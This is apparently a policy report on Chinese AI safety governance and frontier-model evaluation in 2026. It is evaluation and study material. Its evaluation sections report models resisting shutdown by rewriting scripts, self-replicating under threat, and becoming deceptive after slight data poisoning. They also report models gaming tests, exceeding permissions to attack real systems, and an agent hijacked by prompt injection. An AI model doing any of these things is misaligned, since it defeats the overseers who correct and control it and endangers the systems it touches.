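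Standards work can move faster when a popular product has visible security problems, as seems to have happened with AI agents in 2026. In February and March, Chinese agencies issued a series of warnings about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had spread rapidly in China. TC260 soon released a draft practice guide on how to install, configure, use and remove it. The committee's 90-page report on agents that spring identified 11 threats and proposed eight standards. AI Safety in China reports that six of these have priority for the next one to two years, starting with a basic security framework. The annual framework, which did not give agents their own section until September, seems to have mattered less.

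By contrast, weapons misuse and loss of control have not become part of the filing test, even though both appeared in version 1.0 and got more space in version 2.0. TC260's later guidelines on AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. Unlike labelling, these risks were not already covered by a legal duty, and unlike OpenClaw, they had not caused a public problem that agencies needed to address immediately.

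Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives a more political explanation for the annual updates. It argues that the CAC became more cautious about new binding rules after regulating generative AI, and that it uses TC260's frameworks to keep its influence. If that explanation is right, a new framework could substitute for regulation as well as prepare for it. The article calls version 1.0 a "declaration" and version 2.0 an "instruction manual", with more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life.

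The change in drafters between versions fits this explanation but does not prove it. CNCERT led the work on version 2.0. The China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre were among the drafters of version 3.0, according to the official notice carried by Xinhua. The leading drafters of both versions were close to the CAC, so the frameworks are better evidence of that agency's thinking than of any agreement among ministries.

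Sheehan and Singer considered whether version 2.0 was meant as diplomacy and concluded that its main audience was domestic. They pointed out that the CAC released it during China's cybersecurity week, and that Chinese diplomats took a different AI initiative to the United Nations the following week. The frameworks do come with official English translations, and version 3.0 promotes WAICO as a place for international cooperation, so a sceptic could read their passages on catastrophe as diplomacy.

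Xi's words give the latest framework more political weight. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American AI safety organization MIRI, records his call in July 2026 for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". Version 3.0 repeats this wording almost exactly in its principle on loss of control. Officials now have good reason to show that they are working on the subject, but they could do so with another plan or guideline instead of a serious test.

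A framework can affect how officials behave even without a new rule. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a China Daily interview, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), that version 3.0 was not mandatory but could serve as a benchmark for regulators. A company that ignored it might face awkward questions after an accident. This pressure works best where the framework gives clear instructions, as it does on managing an agent's permissions. It is weaker on catastrophic risk, where the framework gives companies no threshold to follow.

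### A company goes first

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, has now set thresholds for itself. On 3 December 2026 it published a summary of its policy on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. As Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains, the company will place each new model at one of three levels in each of these areas:

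| Level | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Less capable than the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further analysis, strict safeguards and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

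DeepSeek says that before openly releasing any model, it will test the model without the filters that protect its hosted service. This addresses a weakness in the filing test, which a model can pass because of safeguards that are lost when someone downloads it.

The levels compare a model with its competitors, so a dangerous ability could fall into L1 simply because another open model is already better at it. That makes some sense for judging how much additional harm a release would cause, but it is less reassuring if several companies each publish slightly stronger models and cite one another's releases as justification.

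DeepSeek's own employees will make most of these judgments. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts when it thinks they are necessary. Liu notes that such promises are hard to rely on when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The policy does not give a regulator the right to repeat the tests or overrule the result.

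WG9 could base a national standard on the policy, replacing the comparisons with fixed thresholds and requiring outside testers to check them. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University have proposed part of the system this would need. They suggested a permanent centre to assess open-source models, with common methods and stricter treatment for models that could cause serious harm if they spread. According to AI Safety in China, they saw no urgent need to regulate open models yet, but thought this could change quickly if capabilities jumped.

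A standard of this kind would need a body able to run the tests and a rule requiring developers to have their models tested before release. TC260 can write the test method. The CAC could add the tests to the filing for public services, but another body, most likely the State Council or the legislature, would have to require them for models released only as downloads.

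## Who in China can test a frontier model for severe risks?

Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and Concordia AI have all published tests of AI models for severe risks such as cyberattacks. Together they could probably do much of the technical evaluation a Chinese regulator would need. But none of them can make a company hand over a model before release, and most of their published tests covered models already available to the public.

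| Organization | What it is | Public work on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research institute | Broad tests of 13 models, February 2026 |
| CAICT | Institute under MIIT | Cyber misuse of coding models; models that exceed their permissions |
| Concordia AI | Independent social enterprise in Beijing | Monitoring of over 80 models; a test commissioned by DeepSeek |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed research centre | Safety evaluations, and adversarial testing with Singapore |
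| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Safety institute for the city of Beijing | A set of frontier risk tests, February 2026 |
| Centres tied to the security ministries | State testing and research bodies | Warnings about AI agents, but no known frontier-model results |

### Yellow lines and red lines

Test scores are hard to interpret until someone decides which scores are too dangerous. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI tried to set such limits in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, now in version 2.0. A companion document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), adapts the framework to models that anyone can download. Concordia wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models.

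The framework sets red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early-warning signs. A developer whose model reaches a yellow line should strengthen safety and security. The areas with their own red lines include cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

The two lines create three zones. A developer can release a model in the green zone as usual and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model enters the red zone, the developer should suspend its development, deployment or both.

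Version 2.0 often assumes that the developer can restrict access, watch for abuse and withdraw a model that causes trouble. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this after release. They keep the same lines but want evaluators to issue warnings at a lower level of capability. They set this safety margin by considering the deployment environment, the source of the threat, the capability the model provides and the resilience of society. For the model in the power-grid example, evaluators would ask who could run it and where, who might want to attack a grid, how much of the attack the model could perform, and how quickly grid operators could recover.

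Tse and colleagues cite evidence that a user who adapts a model with ordinary training data can weaken its safeguards without meaning any harm. They also say that well-resourced attackers are the main misuse risk for the largest open-weight models, because running and retraining these models takes so much computing power and skill.

The companion document leaves out loss of control because it found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse. That choice is debatable, since a company can switch off a misbehaving model that it hosts but not the copies other people run after downloading the weights.

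The document carries some weight with industry because Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models, helped write it. But the lines have no legal force, so a developer that found its model in the red zone would have to decide for itself whether to stop.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

The laboratory first applied the framework in 2025, in seven areas of risk. It placed recent frontier models in the green and yellow zones and none in the red. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updated the tests in five of the seven areas: cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It did not update the tests for biological and chemical risks or for collusion between AI agents.

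The February 2026 report covers 13 models, eight from Chinese companies and five from American ones. The Chinese models include Kimi K2, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.1 and Qwen3-max, and the American ones include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The laboratory chose from models available by 31 January 2026, so it studied released products.

For cyber offence, the researchers asked how much a model could help a human attacker and how much it could do alone. They measured the first with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model tries to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. The models quickly solved easy and moderately hard challenges, but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code). When a first attempt failed, the models were poor at finding the error and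 trying a different approach.

The laboratory used PACEbench, a collection of simulated networks, to measure what a model could do alone. The model has to find a weak machine, work out how to exploit it and complete the attack. AI Safety in China reported in late 2025 that seven frontier models tested on an earlier version succeeded at some tasks with a single vulnerability but did much worse on networks with several machines, and that none got past real defences such as web application firewalls. Liu and colleagues expanded the collection to 32 environments in four types of scenario.

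The other tests had more varied results:

- **Deception:** Models became dishonest across unrelated subjects after training on data in which only 1 to 5 percent of the examples were bad.
- **Persuasion:** Newer reasoning models were much better than earlier ones at changing opinions. A new training method reduced these opinion shifts by up to 62 percent.
- **Uncontrolled AI research:** Agents that built up their own memory and tools sometimes learned unsafe shortcuts or reused unsafe tools. Reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection.
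- **Self-replication:** The researchers put agents under repeated threat of termination, with limited resources, to see whether they would copy themselves to other machines. They identified dangerous behaviour aimed at survival.

The deception result matters most for open-weight models. Anyone who retrains one could make it dishonest with a small amount of bad data, perhaps by accident, and the original developer's tests would not reveal this.

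Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the broadest set of tests among these organizations, and its team includes Zhou Bowen, who also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards. But its cyber results cover only models from before February 2026. Developers have worked especially hard to fix the weaknesses that limited those models, such as poor long-term planning, so a regulator could not use results like these to clear a model released in December.

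### Concordia's monitoring platform

Concordia AI tests models continually to keep its results current. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform gives models a risk index in each area. The platform's first report, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covered four areas in 2025. Over the previous year, the highest index any model reached rose by 31 percent for cyber offence, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control.

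The GPT and Claude families were among the most capable models at the time but had consistently low indices in every area, so the index must reflect safeguards as well as capability. This makes it useful for comparing hosted services, but less useful for open-weight models, because a user can remove the safeguards that lowered the index.

Concordia launched version 2.0 in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and by then it was monitoring more than 80 models from 16 companies, according to Xinhua's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026). Concordia also released a database of more than 200 sets of safety tests.

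The trend was worse in 2026 than in 2025. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse had been improving in the first quarter, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had just introduced a new version of the platform, so some of this rise may come from changes in the tests.

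### A test that DeepSeek paid for

The platform compares many models, and in November 2026 Concordia published a much more detailed assessment of one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the outcome. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

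Concordia tested the model with and without additional guardrails (protections such as filters on its answers). It compared the model with DeepSeek's April version and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

| Area | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Can help users find and exploit vulnerabilities, but cannot complete an attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on selected tests and may help with laboratory problems and with reading DNA and protein sequences |
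| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but is not the strongest of the models tested |
| Harmful manipulation | Manipulates less subtly than the April version; avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but still clearly less than other models |
| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods |

In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and best open-weight models. Under the policy DeepSeek published a week later, a new model with this profile would fall into L1, the least restricted level, and its release would not need approval from the company's ethics committee.

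Some safety results were much less reassuring than the capability results. Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of relevant cases to avoid being switched off. Guardrails reduced this to 12 percent. When Concordia attacked the model with prompts that adapted to its defences, the model's safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

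Concordia AI found that the model often recognized the shutdown test as a test, which makes the 40 percent figure hard to interpret. The model might have behaved better, as if it were being watched, or worse, as if nothing real were at stake. It also sometimes searched for answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment, which is another reason to treat these numbers with some caution.

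The evaluators had black-box access, meaning they sent prompts and read the model's answers without examining its internal workings. This is enough to measure how well the model resists prompts designed to get around its refusals, but not how dangerous it would become if someone downloaded the weights and retrained it to remove those refusals.

The timing also limits the report's influence. If "0813" refers to 13 August, the report came out 15 weeks after that version of the model, so its findings were not public when users had to decide whether to adopt it. It could still inform existing users and DeepSeek's decisions about the next model.

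### What CAICT has tested

CAICT is closer to the state than Concordia or Shanghai AI Laboratory because it belongs to MIIT. In November 2025 it published full results from a safety test of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. The test covered malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware.

CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. AI Safety in China gives the main figures on misuse:

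| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Non-experts ask for attack code in plain language | Working attack code in 32.7% of attempts |
| Same test, stricter measure | 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes |
| Advanced prompts designed to get around safeguards | Models refused less than 40% |
| Requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes | Models resisted 53.7% |

These measures are much closer to frontier evaluation than the CAC's filing test. CAICT looked at whether the model refused and whether the code worked when someone without expertise used it. But the test did not establish whether that person could have found something equally useful online, or how much harm an attacker could do with the code. A script that exploits an old, widely patched flaw is much less dangerous than a new way into a power grid.

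CAICT published a long report on AI safety at the same time. It recommended prioritizing risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control over advanced AI a "medium-low" priority because the harm would be very severe but seemed unlikely in the near term. It did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which AI Safety in China found surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed those risks in public. CAICT also acknowledged that Chinese safety tests concentrated on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests put more emphasis on frontier risks.

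By October 2026, CAICT's own tests had given it a more immediate reason to worry about control. Hu Naying, deputy head of a safety governance department there, wrote in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that CAICT had tried to reproduce incidents reported by AI companies and research groups. Under certain test conditions, some frontier models exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems. CAICT also found that a model could expand the scope of its actions when something blocked its goal.

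Hu wrote that the incidents did not prove that AI was generally out of control, and that some tests ran without protections that ordinary users would have. But she thought China still needed better methods for testing models during development, measuring dangerous autonomous abilities and monitoring models after release. She called for independent tests before highly autonomous models are released, and for new tests after a major update or when a model gains new tools or permissions.

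This is one of the clearest public statements from inside a government institute that existing tests are inadequate. CAICT could build on its existing AI safety assessments. In 2026 it invited Chinese companies to register for a new round, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But a company that expects a bad result can choose not to register.

### MIIT's other benchmark

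A second MIIT institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, is working on AI safety tests. In July 2026 it began recruiting companies and experts to help build a benchmark for generative AI. The centre said that existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standard testing platform.

The benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Chen reports that it will cover 31 risks in five categories. The national standard behind the CAC's filing test also has 31 risks in five categories, so the centre probably based its list on that standard. The benchmark will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated "fuzzing", in which software sends a system large numbers of unusual inputs to find what makes it fail.

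None of the benchmark's six dimensions concerns dangerous capabilities, and the announcement did not mention weapons or loss of control. Better testing for jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards, would still help against every kind of misuse. The benchmark could also make it easier for companies to show that they comply with existing rules. But MIIT could not use it to find out whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. CAICT, another MIIT institute, has already tested models for something similar.

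### The two Beijing institutes

BAAI is a government-backed research centre with different origins from the similarly named Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) lists BAAI, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory among the bodies that have done substantial work on safety evaluation. That work ranges from checking for content harmful to China's image to testing whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of such evaluations is sometimes unclear.

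BAAI has also worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It therefore has more experience testing models with a foreign partner than most Chinese institutes. The United States has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to it and could complicate similar work with Americans.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance functions like a safety institute for the city. Its director, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could threaten human survival. In February 2026 the institute's researchers published *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for frontier risks that they developed with scientists from the Academy.

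Zeng also has a link to the CAC through the World Internet Conference, which the agency organizes. He co-leads the conference's AI safety programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. In November 2026 their group published the conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which assessed how prepared 24 countries were for frontier risks. Most had reasonably good institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying that companies comply. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

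The same group recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment whenever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommended that they set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to roll back or shut down a model. Staff from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the project. The report does not represent the official position of any country or institution, but the CAC could easily find experts who favour such a rule.

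### The security ministries

The security ministries probably know the most about real attackers but publish the least about AI models. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and the Third Research Institute are the two security centres that supply vice-chairs to TC260's AI safety working group. Neither has a known public record of testing a frontier model for severe risks.

Some of their work on AI products is public. In March 2026, the Ministry of State Security issued guidance on the OpenClaw agent titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", after CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency centre, had warned that hidden instructions on a web page could trick the agent into leaking data. The ministry warned that people could use the agent to spread misinformation. AI Safety in China reports that the manual's title attracted more than a million views on the social network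 RedNote.

Finding flaws in an agent is different from measuring whether a model can create new attacks, but it requires some of the same skills. These centres may also be running classified tests. Secrecy would be normal for this work, so the absence of published results is weak evidence that they lack the ability. But without published results, companies, foreign governments and even other ministries will find it hard to assess what the centres can do.

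### Why China's "AI safety institute" does not test models

After the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, Britain and the United States each created a government institute to test frontier models. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a network of existing institutions and had no testing programme of its own when Singer and colleagues studied it in June 2025.

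It grew out of a competition to become China's national institute. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese speakers supported creating one, and that month Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In July the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some experts took as encouragement. Rival groups then set up institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. By September Zeng was presenting a national research network in a speech at the United Nations, but no official announcement followed for months.

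The network finally appeared in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now works at Tsinghua University, said it was equivalent to other countries' safety institutes and had government support.

The members include several of the organizations that had seemed likely to compete for the role:

- Tsinghua University, where the network has its address and telephone number
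- BAAI
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another institute under MIIT

Unlike the others, CCID had little previous connection with AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or represent the interests of AI development. The people behind the network include Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Both have warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI.

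Because CnAISDA is a network, the government did not have to choose one institution over the others. This structure also largely explains why CnAISDA does not test models. Three of its members already do, and a central testing programme would have raised the question of whose methods, staff and computers to use. The network's main purpose was to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues add that this let China join international discussions without imposing binding safety requirements that might hold back its own developers.

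CnAISDA also lacked the means to test frontier models. In June 2025 it did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff.

The network's place in the bureaucracy is also uncertain. Singer and colleagues think the NDRC may have been the department that gave it government support. Even if it was, that support would not mean that the NDRC controls the network or has given it authority over companies. The Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", while the English name reverses them, which suggests that the founders had two audiences in mind.

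The network has had some influence as a platform. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, in July 2025 the network hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people might misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. But to have a model evaluated, a regulator would still have to go to one of the network's members.

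### What companies let outsiders see

Chinese developers have made two sets of voluntary safety commitments. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, signed the international set at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined in early 2025. Signatories promised to publish frameworks with thresholds that would trigger safety measures. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that MIIT guides, gathered signatures for the domestic set from 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

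Despite these promises, companies rarely publish test results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results specific to that model for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. For nine models, about 1 percent, the results were available at or before launch. For 813, it found no safety disclosure, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report.

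At least five of the nine companies had signed one or both sets of commitments: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.AI. The other four companies were Baidu, ByteDance, Moonshot and StepFun.

The count probably makes frontier practice look somewhat worse than it is. It goes back to 2021, before most companies anywhere published such results, and with 857 releases it must include many models that were never near the frontier. Companies must also have tested many models without publishing the results, because every company that files a public chatbot with the CAC has to submit a security assessment. But those assessments mostly cover content, so they would not fill the gap in published results on weapons or loss of control even if the CAC released them.

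SemiAnalysis stopped counting before Concordia AI published its assessment of DeepSeek's model and before DeepSeek published its risk policy. Other companies have also become more careful with individual models. Concordia reported in September 2026 that Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that Moonshot had curbed its Kimi model's cyber offence abilities. A staged release could let outside testers examine a model before its weights become public, if the company gives them access.

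Testers would need early access to a model's weights, not just to a chatbot, so that they could retrain the model as an attacker might. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory can get the weights of open models once companies publish them, but before then they depend on the developer's cooperation.

The company in the power-grid example could therefore get a useful independent test if it wanted one. It could hire Concordia on the terms that DeepSeek accepted, or ask CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory for help. It could also choose the evaluator, limit the evaluator's access, decide when testing begins and release the model before testing is finished.

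## How do promotion and safety duties compete inside the same institutions?

The NDRC and MIIT would both have a say in whether a Chinese company could release a dangerous model, and both are also responsible for spreading AI through the economy quickly. The government has published numerical targets for adoption but none for safety. Chinese leaders deny that the two aims conflict and describe safety as a condition of growth. Regulators have treated it that way when dealing with political content and visible accidents, but they have mostly put growth ahead of preventing weapons misuse and loss of control.

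### How the NDRC became the coordinator

Until 2023 the NDRC dealt with AI mainly by planning computing infrastructure. Sheehan suggests that its coordinating role came out of a wider policy change after ChatGPT, when leaders who had just cracked down on Chinese technology companies reconsidered how much to control or encourage them. If he is right, the NDRC got the job partly because leaders thought the state was holding companies back.

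The evidence for its present role ranges from published documents to rumour:

| Claim about the NDRC | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It leads the AI Plus plan | The State Council's published plan tells it to coordinate the work |
| It has a say in AI regulation | It has signed key rules in second place since mid-2023 |
| It helps shape AI legislation | One of its officials announced the November 2026 push for a comprehensive law |
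| It takes part in talks on restricting model exports | Press reports only |
| It oversees CnAISDA | An NDRC official confirmed the network's government backing; Sheehan heard privately that the network is under the NDRC |
| One of its vice-chairs leads a working group across ministries | Hearsay that Sheehan could not confirm |

The Commerce Ministry leads the export talks, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, so the NDRC's role as coordinator doesn't seem to include running every important discussion about AI. There is also no public case of the NDRC overruling another ministry on AI.

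The NDRC's connections may matter more than its title. He Lifeng, a former NDRC chairman, is now a vice premier and runs the office of the Party's Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. He also handles economic relations with the United States, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie heads the NDRC. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, has the NDRC in his cabinet portfolio. Sheehan says he does not know how much these ties matter in total. NDRC officials could probably use them to warn top leaders about a dangerous model quickly, but the agency's main job is promoting economic growth.

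The NDRC's March 2025 work report called for building safety and ethics into AI research and applications. Concordia AI identified this as the agency's first explicit statement of this kind. The NDRC also announced a venture fund for emerging technologies, including AI.

### What AI Plus asks for

The State Council issued the AI Plus plan in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and sets three dates:

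| Year | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications above 70% |
| 2030 | Adoption above 90% |
| 2035 | China has fully entered an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" |

The plan does not explain how to calculate adoption, so officials have some freedom in claiming success. As a rough guide to the pace, China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports that China had more than 700 million users of generative AI in June 2026, about half the population and 98 million more than six months earlier. Most of them ask a chatbot questions rather than delegate work to an agent.

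Safety is the last of eight supporting tasks in the plan. It includes monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the dangers listed are opaque models, hallucinations and discrimination. Officials would have to explain missing the 70 percent target, but the plan sets no numerical target for weapons-misuse testing that they could be held to.

The Party's October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan have a similar emphasis. They call for carrying out AI Plus in full and seizing the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial use, and then for stronger governance through laws, policies, norms for applications and ethical principles. Xinhua reported that the NDRC said at its November 2026 press conference that, in this period, it would start with uses such as mining, work at height and disaster relief, and continue building national test bases for AI in manufacturing, energy,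 transport and medicine.

Several of these uses would make dangerous jobs safer. But putting AI into energy and transport also makes a failure or an attack more damaging, so the planners have their own reason to want reliable models. Whether they act on it depends partly on how their superiors judge them. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of conference reports he wrote with Triolo and colleagues, Alvin Wang Graylin found that regional leaders are judged on four measures: jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. By these measures, a dangerous model would count against them only after it had caused unrest or economic damage.

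State ownership adds another conflict. Central and local governments are seeking shares in AI start-ups, Graylin writes, and the state already owns part of DeepSeek. An official deciding whether to delay a DeepSeek model would therefore be regulating a company the government partly owns.

### MIIT promotes AI and owns the testers

MIIT also has both duties, promotion and safety, in a more practical form. On 9 November 2026, it and five other departments named 34 factories to develop as national leaders in smart manufacturing. Xinhua reported that these factories use AI in more than 70 percent of their operating scenarios and have built over 1,000 industrial agents. On the safety side, MIIT leads on the AI ethics rules and controls CAICT and a second institute that is building a safety benchmark.

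CAICT tries to reconcile the two duties in its publications. Its January 2026 blue book on AI safety governance describes AI Plus as a "development flywheel" and argues that the industry can grow sustainably only with a "safety core". CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, put more weight on competition in an article that year for *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, citing Xi's view that faster AI development was a strategic question for China.

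The arrangement has advantages. MIIT's staff know the companies, and the companies have reasons to stay on good terms with MIIT, so they may share more with it than with a regulator they feared. After 17 of them signed safety commitments in December 2024, CAICT asked for details of their safety teams and test data by the following March. It also recommended that they look at the risk frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic.

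Still, these were only requests. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers in 2025, judged that no Chinese company had fulfilled the separate commitments made at the Seoul summit. DeepSeek did not join the domestic commitments when CnAISDA renewed them that July, although it has since published its own policy.

There is no public evidence that MIIT has suppressed a bad result. CAICT rated two Chinese coding models as high risk and published the finding, and one of its officials wrote openly about models attacking real systems. The conflict would arise when MIIT had to act on a result. If CAICT found that a model could help someone shut down a power grid, it would report this to a ministry that also wants the model used in factories. The 2023 reform tried to separate "athletes from referees" in research funding, but nobody has done the same for AI testing.

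### How leaders describe the balance

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities as well as risks China had never faced. He called for self-reliance and a focus on applications, along with the monitoring and emergency systems that later appeared in AI Plus. Another session two months earlier had placed AI risks under public security, together with disasters, industrial accidents, and food and drug safety.

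At Davos in January 2025, Ding compared safety to a car's brakes, rejecting the idea that development and safety contradict each other. He also promised that China would not engage in "reckless international competition". Premier Li Qiang sounded less certain that July, when he said that how to balance development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society", according to Taipei Times (2025).

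Xi gave his fullest public statement on AI in July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he began with openness and innovation, encouraging open source, and then turned to security. He wanted AI "always under human control" and near the end called for constant improvement of "measures to forestall loss of control". He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

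Specialists disagreed about the significance of Xi Jinping's mention of loss of control. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called it his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She was not sure he meant what Western safety researchers mean, because Chinese officials also use "control" for political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group saw a real change in stance. She wrote that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches and became more interested in it as Chinese models approached the frontier. She left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

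In November 2026, *Qiushi* published a stronger warning in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay under the byline Qing Yuan. The essay said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differed from human expectations and could even threaten human survival. It also reported that criminals had used AI in 2026 for automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities around the world.

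*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan calls the *Qiushi* essay's warning about human extinction the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The same post notes that some readers take it as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. The warning is one sentence in a long argument about global governance that also attacks export controls and exclusive clubs of countries. The essay concludes that no country can handle these risks alone, which also supports the case for the international bodies China promotes. But such sentences do not appear in *Qiushi* by accident, and a writer who only wanted to promote WAICO could have left out human extinction.

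### The answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged AI companies to advance their models more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presented this as a response to the proposed slowdown.

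Guo could object to more than the proposed slowdown. Associated Press' *China rejects Anthropic CEO’s call to curb its AI development* (2026) reported that Amodei had also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger and asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China. The state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Any Chinese spokesperson would have rejected that combination, so Guo's reply is poor evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer that applied equally to both countries.

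On the day Guo spoke, TC260 released version 3.0 of its safety framework, which warns about models that deceive their evaluators. The framework and Guo's remarks are consistent if the official position is that AI is dangerous and that China should keep building it. A July commentary by Zhong Yan on the *Qiushi* website comes close to stating this position. After OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Zhong argued that countries should speed up governance while developing AI, and by no means refuse the technology. Zhong also criticized the European Union for hindering innovation and the United States for neglecting safety.

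Chinese experts can disagree in public. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, Zeng Yi said it was better to slow down slightly on superintelligent AI and lay solid safety foundations than to rush. No ministry has adopted this position.

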